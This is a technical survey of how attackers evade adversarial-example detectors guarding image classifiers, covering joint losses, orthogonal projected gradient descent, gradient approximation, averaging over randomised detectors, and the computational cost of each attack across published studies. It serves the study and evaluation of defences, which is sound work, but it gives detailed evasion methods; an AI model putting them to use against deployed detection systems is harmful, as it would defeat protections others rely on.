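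Carlini and Wagner treated "detected" as one more class. For a classifier with N classes, they built a function with N + 1 scores. The first N are the classifier's own, and the extra one is

(Z_D + 1) × (the classifier's highest score)

Z_D is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8, for "truck". If Z_D is 0.5, the extra score is 12, so the combined function labels the image "detected". If Z_D is −0.5, the extra score is 4, so the label is "truck". This works as long as the highest score is positive. An image that the combined function labels "cat" therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector.

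An attacker could combine the classifier and detector into one function, with "detected" as an extra class, and run the Carlini-Wagner attack on it as if it were an ordinary network. Each step of the attack narrows the gap between the target class and its highest-scoring rival, which may be another class or "detected". In 2017 the attack succeeded on every image against a detector that was a separate neural network.

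The same construction failed against a detector that randomly switches off parts of the classifier and measures how much its answers vary, which still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the detector's use of probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, whereas raw scores usually vary by about one order. As a result, no single value of the constant c in their attack suited the whole search. They switched to a loss that added up the raw-score margins from several fixed versions of the network, and this succeeded 98% of the time.

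The joint attack in *USAD* has no adjustable weight. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a weight between 0 and 1 and notes that the loss with the larger scale may otherwise dominate the gradients. Its detector compares the outputs of two models, one that finds objects and one that outlines them, and flags an image if they disagree. An attack on both models at once left the object-finding model with an accuracy score of 0.12 and an agreement score of 0.34. When the attack also aimed for agreement, the agreement score rose to 0.52 and the accuracy score rose to 1.2. The attack was still very damaging, but it gave up a little of that damage to increase agreement.

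An attack on a detector with several parts may need several weights. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) has two scores, and the paper's attack has a weight for each. Trying every combination of five values per weight would take 25 runs. The paper avoids this by putting the scores on a common scale, combining them and searching over a single weight.

### How the two gradients conflict

Suppose an image has only two pixels, so that every possible version of it is a point on a map with the original at the centre. The classifier gives the wrong label anywhere at least 4 units to the east. The detector's alarm score is zero at the centre, rises by 0.8 for each unit east and falls by 0.6 for each unit north, and the detector flags any image that scores above 1. The nearest point that is misclassified but not flagged is 4 units east and about 3.7 units north.

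The attacker moves one unit per step. Going due east fools the classifier fastest, while going 0.8 units west and 0.6 units north lowers the alarm score fastest. These directions partly oppose each other, so progress towards one goal undoes some of the progress towards the other.

Suppose the attacker adds the two directions, multiplying the detector's by a weight. At a weight of 0.25, the image heads almost due east. The detector is already flagging it by the time the classifier mislabels it, and the alarm score keeps rising, so the attack never succeeds. At a weight of 1, the eastward and westward parts nearly cancel. The image takes 13 steps to get 4 units east, and by then it has gone more than 12 units north. At a weight of 0.8, it meets both conditions after 7 steps.

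Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this problem "perturbation waste". An attack wastes perturbation when it satisfies one condition by far more than it needs to while the other remains unmet. At a weight of 1, for instance, the attacker uses most of the perturbation to lower an alarm score that was already low enough. If the perturbation limit were 10 units, the image would reach it before fooling the classifier.

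On this map, one weight works for the whole journey. In a real network, both gradients change direction as the image changes, so a weight that works at the start may not work at the end. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that in the worst case no single weight works throughout, and the attacker has to adjust it during the search.

Researchers can measure the conflict by the cosine of the angle between two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. On the map it is −0.8. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) compared several versions of a small MNIST classifier and found that this cosine almost perfectly predicted how often an attack on one version would fool another. They also trained pairs of networks to have gradients at right angles.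 An attack on one network fooled its partner about 17% of the time, compared with about 92% for pairs trained to have parallel gradients. The experiment paired small classifiers with each other, not with detectors, but the result suggests that a defender could train a detector to make the conflict worse.

### Ways to waste fewer steps

The most direct remedy is to search for a good weight. This can take a lot of computation, because testing each weight usually means running the whole attack again.

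Another approach is to work on one component at a time. In the version that Bryniarski and colleagues call selective gradient descent, the attacker follows the classifier's gradient whenever the classifier is right and the detector's gradient whenever the classifier is wrong. The attacker doesn't have to choose a weight, and no step goes towards a condition that the image already meets. But the steps can still undo each other. On the map, the first four steps move the image east until it fools the classifier, with an alarm score of 3.2. The next step lowers the score to 2.2 but moves the image back west, so the classifier is right again. Another step east fools the classifier again but raises the score to 3.0. Together, those two steps lower the score by only 0.2, and the whole attack takes 17 steps.

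Carlini and Wagner had already used a simpler version with two phases. They first made a complete adversarial example, then altered it until the detector no longer flagged it. This let them use a different constant in each phase.

Tramèr and colleagues continued the first phase until the wrong class led by a small margin, so that the label wouldn't change back as soon as they began attacking the detector. The defence had a separate detector for each class and accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted class did. Its designers had also attacked the classifier first, but in the second phase they raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, and the detector with that score might not belong to the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised only its detector's score. With 100 steps for each of the nine wrong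 classes in CIFAR-10, they reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent, the main method of Bryniarski and colleagues, removes the conflicting part of each step. If g_c is the direction that fools the classifier and g_d the direction that evades the detector, the attacker moves along

g_c − (g_c · g_d / ‖g_d‖²) g_d

The second term is the part of g_c that lies along g_d. What remains is at right angles to g_d, so a small step in that direction barely changes the alarm score. Once the classifier is wrong, the attacker swaps the two gradients and lowers the alarm score without disturbing the label. (Under the usual notation, the formula printed in the 2021 paper, and again in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), only rescales one of the gradients. The formula above follows the method as Bryniarski and colleagues describe it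 in words.)

On the map, the projected step goes 0.6 east and 0.8 north. The alarm score stays at zero, and after seven steps the classifier mislabels the image.

| Method on the map | Steps | Where the image ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Joint loss, weight 0.25 | Never succeeds | – |
| Joint loss, weight 0.8 | 7 | 4.2 east, 5.6 north |
| Joint loss, weight 1 | 13 | 4.1 east, 12.3 north |
| One component at a time | 17 | 4.4 east, 4.2 north |
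| Orthogonal projection | 7 | 4.2 east, 5.6 north |

Projection takes exactly the same path as the joint loss with a weight of 0.8. At every step, the formula effectively calculates a weight from the angle between the gradients. Projection is no faster than a joint loss with the right weight, but the attacker doesn't have to search for that weight.

Projection doesn't always work better against real detectors. Bryniarski and colleagues tested both of their methods against a detector that uses the classifier's inner activations. With a tight perturbation limit and a false-positive rate of 5%, selective gradient descent, which works on one component at a time, succeeded on 83% of images and projection on 37%. With a limit about three times as large, both succeeded every time. Against two other detectors, the methods were within about two percentage points of each other at the tight limit. An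 attacker facing an unfamiliar detector would do well to try both. A 2026 evaluation of *GeoDetect*, a detector for models that handle both images and text, still uses selective gradient descent.

Sometimes the attacker can avoid the conflict by choosing a different goal. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores change. They altered the image they were attacking until its scores matched those of a clean image from another class. Since the detector works from the scores, an image with normal-looking scores tends to pass. The attack always fooled the classifier. One version of the detector, whose designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, caught only 17% of the resulting images, so an attacker who discarded the flagged images would lose about one in six.

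### Breaking the work factor into parts

For a gradient attack on both components, the extra computation comes from four places:

work factor = (cost per step) × (number of steps) × (number of restarts) × (number of weights tried)

Each term is a ratio to the attack that takes the least computation on the undefended classifier. Suppose that attack takes 20 steps from a single start. With the detector, each step takes 1.5 times as much computation, and the attack needs 80 steps. The attacker runs it from two starting points with each of five weights, so the work factor is 1.5 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 60.

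If the same weight works for other images, the attacker needs to search for it only once, and each further image takes 1.5 × 4 × 2 = 12 times the baseline computation. Over 100 images, the average is about 12.5 times the baseline.

Even for the first image, the factor is 60 only if the attacker runs every combination. If the attacker stops at the first success, and the third weight works from its first starting point, the attack takes five runs instead of ten and the factor is 30. The terms also affect one another. An attack with a poor weight can need more steps, and a few short runs from different starting points may succeed where one long run gets stuck.

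#### Cost per step

The first term depends on how the detector is built. A side network like the one Metzen and colleagues designed uses activations that the classifier has already computed, so it adds only the computation in its own layers. A detector that is a separate network has to process the whole image again.

The extra computation also depends on the attack. At each step, a joint loss needs one backward pass through the combined system. Orthogonal projection needs separate gradients for the classifier and the detector, so it takes two backward passes. If the detector reads the classifier's activations, both passes run through the classifier's early layers. An attack that works on one component at a time needs only one gradient, but the attacker still has to run the classifier forward to choose which gradient to compute.

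When a detector takes a lot of computation to run, attackers can often replace it during the search with an approximation that takes less. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked compares each image with all the training images of its predicted class. Their attack still worked when they used a random sample of 100 of those training images, which reduced the number of comparisons at each step by a factor of more than 20.

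A better search can also reduce the number of checks. Tramèr and colleagues studied a detector that runs its own attack on every image, much like the one in *Attack as Defense*, and rejects images whose label takes too many steps to change. It also rejects images whose label is too sensitive to random noise. They made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then looked for a mixture of that image and the original that would pass both tests. They first tried 1,000 mixtures per image, which took several minutes and sometimes missed the right one. They then switched to a binary search, which halves the range after each check, so ten checks locate a mixture as precisely as 1,000 evenly spaced ones. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero, and the detector flagged none of the images.

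#### Steps and restarts

An attack needs more steps when examples that evade the detector are rare or hard to reach. Metzen and colleagues suggest that training a detector on joint attacks may leave fewer images that fool both the classifier and the detector, and may scatter them more irregularly, so that following the gradient is less likely to lead to one. They didn't test this explanation separately.

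Evaluations usually set the number of steps in advance. *GraphRectify*, for example, runs its joint attacks for at most 100 steps, so an attack that needed 400 would end as a censored run.

More computation sometimes achieves little. After Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of the defence that uses one detector per class, they doubled the number of steps to 200 and used ten random starts, but this lowered it by only one more percentage point. Either few evading examples remained within the limit, or finding them required a different attack.

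### Detectors without a usable gradient

All of these attacks need the gradient of the alarm score, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. If a detector rounds brightness values or counts pixels above some level, a tiny change usually has no effect on the result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Other detectors have a gradient that misleads the attacker. For example, *GeoDetect* compares each image's internal representation with those of its nearest neighbours in a batch, and estimates based on a handful of neighbours can be unstable.

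The attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and recording the effect. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, each step takes 3,073 runs of the system. Random sampling can reduce this number but may still need many runs. Tramèr and colleagues also needed many computations to attack a classifier whose designers had deliberately made its output change abruptly with small changes to the input, so that the gradient at any one point was useless. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps, or two million gradient computations per image. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, while ordinary PGD with 400 steps had found adversarial examples only by chance.

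Using a differentiable substitute usually takes much less computation. The attacker finds a smooth function that behaves roughly like the original component, then runs the original on the forward pass and uses the substitute to compute gradients on the backward pass. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes it as a way to attack systems that include JPEG compression, which rounds numbers when compressing an image. Each step then takes about as much computation as a step of an ordinary joint attack, rather than thousands of times as much.

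Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a detector based on steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. The detector calculates the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, rounds them and counts how often each pair of values occurs. They wrote a differentiable substitute for the counting, trained a detector on its output and used that detector's gradients in their attack. The attack succeeded on 98.8% of images at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the best attack by the original detector's designers had succeeded less than 3% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues had replaced the detector's original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network, so their result is stronger evidence about the pixel counts than about the original system.

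Even with the substitute, someone had to work out how to make the counting smooth and then train the network, though only once. The detector also handled only one image per second, so an attack that ran it at each of 1,000 steps would take about 17 minutes per image. Bryniarski and colleagues ran only one of their two methods against it to save time.

Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only on functions that are already almost differentiable. If the smooth substitute differs too much from the real component, its gradient can point the wrong way, and the attacker may need many more steps or never succeed. The attacker can then look for a better substitute, estimate the gradient by sampling, or go back to discarding and retrying, which doesn't need the detector's gradient.

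## Measured costs when the attacker knows the detector

White-box evaluations usually report how often an attack succeeds but seldom how much computation it takes. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2020) is an exception. It reports that one attack on CIFAR-10 took about 40 hours with the paper's detector and one hour without it.

### Forty hours against one

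Their system uses two small neural networks as detectors. One takes the image as input, and the other takes the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image. This gradient is usually large near the boundary between two classes, where attacks that minimize the perturbation tend to stop. The system uses the output of whichever detector is more confident.

The classifier was VGG11, an older image network with 84.41% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. The timed attack was DDN, a minimum-distortion attack that moves the image along the gradient at each step, then shrinks the perturbation if the attack already succeeds and enlarges it if not. The attacker chose a target label for each image and treated "detected" as an eleventh class, as Carlini and Wagner had done. The attack succeeded on every image, with and without the detector. With the detector, the average L2 perturbation rose from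 0.45 to 0.618, which is equivalent to changing each of the image's 3,072 values by about three brightness levels instead of two.

DDN has nothing to train. It runs a separate search for each image and carries nothing over to the next, so the total time grows with the number of images. Li and colleagues describe the 40 hours as time spent training the attacker, but those hours covered attacks on 10,000 images. Each image took 14.4 seconds, compared with 0.36 seconds on the undefended classifier. These figures exclude the time someone spent designing and tuning the attack.

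The paper argues that an attack this slow can't really count as a success, and that the time would become unacceptable on a huge real-world dataset. This is a fair concern for a researcher who has to attack a whole test set, but an attacker who needs one image waits only 14.4 seconds. Attacking all 10,000 images would take an hour if they were split between 40 machines.

It isn't clear where the factor of 40 comes from. One detector takes a gradient as its input, so the attacker has to differentiate a calculation that already contains a backward pass. That usually takes a few times as long as computing an ordinary gradient, so it probably explains only part of the increase. The attack may also have needed more steps or run in smaller batches. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a recent detector evaluation, mentions reducing batch sizes to fit in GPU memory, and a larger combined system reaches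 that limit sooner. Smaller batches take longer without adding any arithmetic, which is one reason *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks on language models in FLOPs. Li and colleagues don't report hardware or a step count, so their hours can't be converted to FLOPs. They also don't report a false-positive rate for the test.

The ratio of 40 is still a lower bound on the work factor, judging by the eight attacks that Li and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10. Targeted DDN was the only one that reached 100% success against the defended system, so it was the fastest of the eight at that success rate. The work factor could be higher for an attacker who will accept any wrong label, because DeepFool, an untargeted attack that usually needs only a few steps, also fooled the undefended classifier every time and probably took less than 0.36 seconds.

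A ninth attack could lower the figure, and the paper's own results give a reason to expect one. Untargeted DDN, which only has to produce some wrong label, evaded the detector on 1.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, while targeted DDN, which has to produce one particular wrong label, evaded it on all of them. Any image that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, so an untargeted attacker can do better than 1.4%. The Carlini-Wagner attack shows the same reversal, with 2.3% untargeted and 32.1% targeted. The untargeted attacks used a different loss, a weighted sum of the classifier's and the detector's losses, which evidently worked badly. If the choice of loss can change the evasion rate from 1.4% to 100%, it could easily change the running time too.

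Untargeted DDN did better on MNIST, succeeding on 94.1% of images, but the average perturbation rose from 0.787 to 10.252. A perturbation of 10 is enough to erase a digit drawn with 100 fully white pixels, so many of these images may no longer have been readable. Li and colleagues are right not to treat them as ordinary successes. They report no running time for this attack, so the result shows a loss of image quality but not how much computation the attack took.

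Their summary of the other attacks favours the defence more, because they count an attack as defeated if it succeeds on fewer than half of the images. By that standard, the detector defeated targeted PGD on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, where 48.5% of the attacks succeeded.

### A white-box attack without gradients

Miller and colleagues tested their own detector, which models the classifier's activations at several layers, against an attacker who knew everything about it. They used CIFAR-10 and set the detector's false-positive rate at 14%. The attacker minimised the perturbation's size plus a constant times two penalties, one for a correct label and one for an alarm.

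This attack went through the image one value at a time, across all three colour channels, without using gradients. It tried changing each value by 0.05 and kept the change if the total fell. It stopped after two consecutive full passes with almost no improvement.

The share of attempts that produced an evading example peaked at about 25%, at an L2 perturbation of about 2.9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is roughly equivalent to changing every value by 0.05. At a perturbation of 2.5, fewer than 40% of attempts fooled the classifier, and the detector missed more than 40% of the images that did.

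Miller and colleagues conclude that beating both the classifier and the detector is not so easy, even with full knowledge of them. But the attack often failed even to fool the classifier. Standard gradient attacks do this almost every time against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, with much smaller perturbations. Some of the failures may come from the conflict between fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and the rest may come from a poor search, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

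The paper reports no running time for this attack, but a rough minimum can be estimated from the procedure. Two passes over 3,072 values take 6,144 trials, and each trial runs the classifier and the detector. Detection took 0.00114 seconds per image on the paper's hardware. If each trial took about as long, the attack needed at least 7 seconds per image. It succeeded at most a quarter of the time.

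A much simpler attacker could probably have done better. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack took 0.72 seconds per successful example on the same hardware, and the detector caught 81% of those examples at a false-positive rate of 12%. An attacker with a copy of the detector could keep the 19% that passed. Each evading example would then take about 0.72 / 0.19 = 3.8 seconds, or 5.3 times as long as without the detector, assuming the attacker can use any image that passes. The defender could raise the time to 18 seconds by using a setting that caught 96% of the examples, but that setting also rejected 28% of harmless images.

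### Ten detectors measured by distortion

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner attacked ten published detectors with full knowledge of each. By their count, five did nothing to make the classifier more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple data. They measured robustness by the average L2 perturbation of the adversarial examples and reported no times or step counts.

Detectors that were neural networks did worst. One defence retrained an MNIST classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, which raised the average perturbation needed for evasion from 2.05 to 2.26. A separate detection network raised it to 2.31. The attack succeeded on every image in both cases, and on CIFAR-10 both increases were below 5%. The side network of Metzen and colleagues raised the average on CIFAR-10 by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

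Some of the ten detectors failed even against attacks that weren't adapted to them. One, which tested the activations of the classifier's inner layers, caught 62% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST but also flagged 37% of harmless images. Another compared a set of images with a set of clean ones, and it couldn't recognise an attack even when all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were adversarial.

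A work factor can be misleading if its baseline is a classifier that nobody would otherwise use. The same problem arose with perturbation size for one MNIST defence, which kept only the 25 combinations of pixels that vary most between images and fed them to a simple network. Attacking this network took a perturbation nearly three times as large as attacking the same kind of network with all 784 combinations. But almost any undefended standard convolutional network required an even larger perturbation and was more accurate.

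Two detectors made a clear difference on MNIST. One of them, which tests how typical an image's last-layer activations are for its class, raised the average perturbation to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. Even this figure may be too high, because the attack searched for images that scored as more typical than half of the training images. Such images would pass any threshold with a false-positive rate below about 50%, so an attacker facing a threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate could have stopped earlier. On CIFAR-10 this detector was useless, since 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals.

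The other detector, which randomly switches off parts of the classifier, raised the average perturbation to 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it raised the average about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. Each step of the attack on this detector took more computation because it ran several fixed versions of the network. The paper doesn't report how many versions, so the size of the increase is unknown.

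These perturbation sizes don't show how much computation the attacker needed, because the Carlini-Wagner attack normally runs for a set number of steps, whether the best image it finds is 2.05 or 3.81 away from the original.

Carlini and Wagner also tested limited-knowledge attackers, who had to attack a copy of the detector. With the extra-class defence, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the real system, at an average perturbation of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an undefended classifier. For the detector based on last-layer activations, 5% of the training data was enough to build a copy that worked just as well. With the randomised detector, 90% of the images also fooled the real system, and 98% did when the attacker allowed a 15% larger perturbation. The attacker has to train the copy only once, but the paper doesn't report how much work that takes.

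### Evaluations since 2025

More recent papers describe their attacks in more detail, but most still don't measure how much work an attacker needs to produce an evading example. *Learning to Verify* runs PGD and APGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) for 80 steps and the Carlini-Wagner attack for 160. All three attacks use knowledge of the detector, and PGD and APGD can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. The paper reports detection rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, and a bypass rate, the share of successful targeted adversarial examples that the detector accepts.

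The bypass rate leaves out attempts that never fooled the classifier. The evaluation keeps only 1,000 examples that fooled it, 100 for each target class. Suppose an attacker needed 2,000 attempts to get those examples, and the detector accepted 100 of them. The bypass rate would be 10%, but only 5% of attempts would have produced an evading example. At 80 steps per attempt, each evading example would have taken 1,600 steps on average, not the 800 calculated from the bypass rate alone.

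*GraphRectify* runs FGSM for one step, PGD for 20, a Carlini-Wagner-style attack for 40, and an APGD-style attack for 100. It attacks every version of the detector using the same images and the same random starting points, so luck in the attack can't explain a difference between versions. The same design could measure a work factor if it added matching runs against the classifier alone and recorded the step at which the attack on each image first succeeded.

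*TriScore* (2026) reports attack success rates for a slightly different kind of detector, one that flags images unlike those the classifier was trained on. The attack combines the classifier's and the detector's losses, and was run with six weights on the detector's loss, from 0 to 4. With the best weight, 86% to 99% of images were misclassified and unflagged at a false-positive rate of 5%, depending on which of four classifiers the detector was protecting. For the classifier Swin-T, 16.3% of images got through when the attack ignored the detector, 99.3% with a weight of 0.5, and 21.6% with a weight of 4. Testing only a weight of 4 would therefore have suggested that the detector stopped nearly four in five attacks. The paper says that TriScore is not robust to this attack.

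The clearest recent account of attack time concerns detectors of AI-generated images, which have a different job from detectors of adversarial examples. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) trains a network, Tricker, that produces an altered image directly, without a new search each time. Training takes less than 2.5 hours on average. The paper compares this with ordinary iterative attacks by asking how many images the attacker has to make before the training pays for itself:

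break-even number = training time / (time per image with the iterative attack − time per image with Tricker)

Tricker's advantage is greatest when the detector's gradients take a long time to compute. Suppose an attacker could train a similar network against the detector of Li and colleagues in 2.5 hours, and that each image then took almost no time. The iterative attack takes 14.4 seconds per image against that detector, so training would save time overall after about 625 images. Against the undefended classifier, where the iterative attack takes 0.36 seconds per image, it would take 25,000 images. A detector that slows each search therefore gives attackers a reason to train a network instead. Nobody has shown that such a network would work against the detector of Li and colleagues.

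In *Shapes are not enough*, a particle physics study, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) altered simulated particle collisions so that a neural network would misclassify them, then trained a detector to recognise the altered ones. On a task that separates collisions producing a Higgs boson from background, the detector reduced the attack's success rate to between 5% and 8%. The attack did not take the detector into account. It also used gradients from separately trained copies of the classifier, because the aim was to imitate simulation errors, which arise independently of the network that later processes the simulated data. The result therefore does not measure how much work it takes to evade the detector.

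The attack did have to pass a check that the attacker knew about, though. Physicists check simulations by comparing the distribution of each feature, and the correlations between features, with real data. For 89% of collisions in the Higgs task, the attack fooled the classifier while barely changing these distributions or correlations.

Bechtle and colleagues calculate that redoing all the linear correlations after each trial change takes on the order of d²n operations, where n is the number of collisions and d is the number of features. They found an exact shortcut that updates only what has changed, which takes on the order of d operations. When they replaced linear correlation with distance correlation, which also picks up non-linear relationships, they knew of no such shortcut, and each trial took on the order of d²n² operations. With 30 features and 1,000 collisions, ignoring constant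 factors, that is 30 operations with the shortcut, 900,000 without it, and 900 million for distance correlation. They had to limit the distance correlation experiment to 2,500 altered collisions for training and 1,000 for testing. The computation needed to satisfy a check can therefore depend heavily on whether someone has found a fast way to calculate the statistic it uses.

The table lists the studies that report the most figures. Arrows point from the figure for the undefended classifier to the figure for the defended system, and a dash marks a missing figure.

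| Study and detector | Attack and data | False-positive rate | Success rate | Average L2 | Time per evading example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, image and gradient networks | Targeted DDN, CIFAR-10 | – | 100% → 100% | 0.45 → 0.618 | 0.36 s → 14.4 s |
| Li and colleagues, same detector | Untargeted DDN, MNIST | – | 100% → 94.1% | 0.787 → 10.252 | – |
| Miller and colleagues, model of activations | One value at a time, CIFAR-10 | 14% | – → 25% | – → 2.9 | – |
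| Miller and colleagues, same detector | Carlini-Wagner, keeping what passes, CIFAR-10 | 12% | – → 19% | – | 0.72 s → 3.8 s (estimate) |
| Carlini and Wagner, extra class | Carlini-Wagner, MNIST | – | 100% → 100% | 2.05 → 2.26 | – |
| Carlini and Wagner, side network | Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | – | – | 0.169 → 0.227 | – |
| Carlini and Wagner, last-layer activations | Carlini-Wagner, MNIST | – | – | 2.05 → 3.81 | – |
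| Carlini and Wagner, random switching-off | Carlini-Wagner, MNIST | – | – → 98% | 2.05 → 3.68 | – |
| *TriScore* | Joint loss, four classifiers | 5% | – → 86–99% | – | – |

Only the top row has a measured time for both systems, and it lacks a false-positive rate.

### Cheap attacks with large ratios

A detector's effect depends heavily on the kind of attack. FGSM takes a single step, so it can't adjust. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Li and colleagues, it fooled the undefended classifier on 31.5% of images but never evaded the detector, so it has no finite ratio. An iterative attack can adjust at each step, and it may be harder to detect even when it ignores the detector. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) describes a detector that measures how sharply brightness changes across an image. PGD examples scored lower on it than FGSM examples, although they fooled the classifier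 more often. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who targeted the score directly could lower it further, but only with a lower success rate or a larger perturbation. It doesn't measure how much work that would take.

Minimum-distortion attacks such as DDN and Carlini-Wagner start out needing more computation, but how much depends on the settings. The original Carlini-Wagner attack took up to 200,000 gradient steps per image. The version in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* takes 200 and uses a fixed constant instead of repeatedly searching for a good one. The version in *GraphRectify* takes 40. Two papers can therefore both report results for "the Carlini-Wagner attack" even though one used thousands of times as many gradient steps as the other.

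There is little data to compare for attacks that change only a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner used JSMA, which changes a small number of pixels by a large amount, and so did Miller and colleagues, but both groups used it only as an attack that ignores the detector. Neither group measured the cost of a version designed to evade it.

An attack that takes little computation on the undefended classifier can have a large ratio, because even modest extra work is large by comparison. Suppose PGD fools a classifier in 8 steps, but needs 200 steps when it also has to evade a detector that makes each step take 1.5 times as much computation. Its total computation rises from 8 units to 300, a ratio of 37.5. If the Carlini-Wagner attack takes 20,000 steps either way, its total rises from 20,000 units to 30,000, a ratio of 1.5. Even with the detector, PGD takes a hundredth of the computation that Carlini-Wagner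 does, so the ratio that matters is 37.5.

The attack that takes the least computation can also change with the success rate the attacker wants. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Li and colleagues, an attacker who wanted to succeed on only 30% of images could fool the undefended classifier with FGSM, which takes one gradient computation. With the detector, the same attacker would have needed targeted PGD, DeepFool or something slower. Li and colleagues did not time these attacks, so the work factor at 30% is unknown and could be quite different from the ratio of 40 for targeted DDN.

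Finally, it is easy to overstate the baseline, the number of steps an attack needs when there is no detector. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that when PGD can fool a classifier, it often needs fewer than 10 steps, although some images take thousands. Three widely used software packages run every step the user requested, even after the attack has succeeded. The paper's version stops when the attack succeeds or when further steps can no longer help, for instance because the search has returned to an earlier point and will only repeat itself. On several ImageNet classifiers, this often reduced the number of steps by a factor of 10 without lowering the success rate. If a researcher records 100 steps for an undefended image that needed only 10, and a joint attack on the same image takes 200, the ratio of steps is 2 when it should be 20.

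## Defences that use randomness or slow computation to raise the attacker's cost

An offline check is less useful to an attacker if the live system may use a different detector. Fisher and colleagues therefore designed their 2024 detector, Neural Fingerprints, to make a new random choice for each input.

### Drawing detectors from a large family

A fingerprint is the average activation of a small, randomly chosen set of neurons in the classifier's last few layers. Fisher and colleagues used sets of 50. For each class, such as "toucan", they calculated this average for real toucans and for other images that an attack had made the classifier label "toucan". They added a fingerprint to that class's bank only if its values differed enough between the two groups. When the classifier labels a new image "toucan", the detector draws fingerprints from the toucan bank and calculates whether their values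 are more likely for a clean toucan or for an attacked image.

On ImageNet, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best version of the detector caught 96.5% to 98.7% of adversarial examples, depending on the classifier and the attack. However, the attacks weren't designed to evade the detector. The tests also used the 20 best fingerprints out of 100,000 sampled, so they don't show how well a random draw from a large bank would do.

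Random selection helps only as far as the detectors disagree about the same image. Suppose each detector in a family catches 93.3% of adversarial examples. If every example has the same 6.7% chance of passing each new draw, the attacker can't use offline checks to find examples more likely to pass the next one. But if 2% of examples pass 90% of the detectors and the other 98% pass only 5% of them, the overall rate is the same and offline checks become useful. The attacker can draw detectors from the family offline and keep only examples that pass three in a row. That takes about 68 candidates for each one kept, and the live system accepts 89% of those, so each success takes about 76 candidates. A single fixed detector would require about 15, so in this example random selection makes the attacker craft five times as many candidates but doesn't prevent offline checking from working.

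Fisher and colleagues wanted fingerprints that share few neurons, so that evading one would help little with the others. They don't report how often an example that passes one draw also passes the next. Even fingerprints with no neurons in common could give the same verdict. For example, if an attack made all the activations in the last layers look like those for an image of a real toucan, the attacked image would probably evade nearly every fingerprint in the bank.

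### Averaging over the randomness

Attackers have a standard way to search for an example that works against most random draws. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, describe how it began. One early defence applied random transformations to each image, and attackers overcame it by applying the same transformations while crafting the attack. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues generalised this as expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker runs the defence n times with fresh random draws r₁ to rₙ and follows the average gradient:

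g = (1/n) · [∇ₓL(x, r₁) + … + ∇ₓL(x, rₙ)]

Here x is the image and L is the loss that the attack uses. Each step takes n times as much computation as with one draw. If the draws are independent, the variance of the average is 1/n of the variance of a single gradient, so the typical error falls by a factor of the square root of n.

Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the loss at an average rate of 1, but the gradient from a single draw has a typical error of 5. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attacker needs to know how often the sign is right. With normally distributed errors, the results are:

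| Samples per step (n) | Typical error | Sign is right | Average progress, in full steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 25 | 1 | 84% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% | 0.95 |

The last column is the share of steps in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one. Averaging 25 samples gives about four times as much progress per step as using a single sample, but takes 25 times the computation. An attacker who can take small steps may therefore need less computation with many noisy single-sample steps, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel across steps. Averaging is more useful when the gradient changes quickly as the attacker alters the image, because the errors then have fewer steps in which to cancel.

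The number of samples the attacker needs depends on how much the detectors' gradients vary, not on how many detectors are in the family. If the gradients vary equally, averaging over a million detectors needs no more samples than averaging over a thousand.

The attacker could also avoid most of the factor of n against Neural Fingerprints. All the fingerprints use activations from the same run of the classifier, so the attacker could average the alarm scores of a thousand fingerprints and compute the gradient with a single backward pass. Fisher and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack.

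### Submitting the same image again

An attacker can also resubmit the same image until it passes. If each submission independently passes with probability p, this takes 1/p tries on average, or about 77 at a detection rate of 98.7%.

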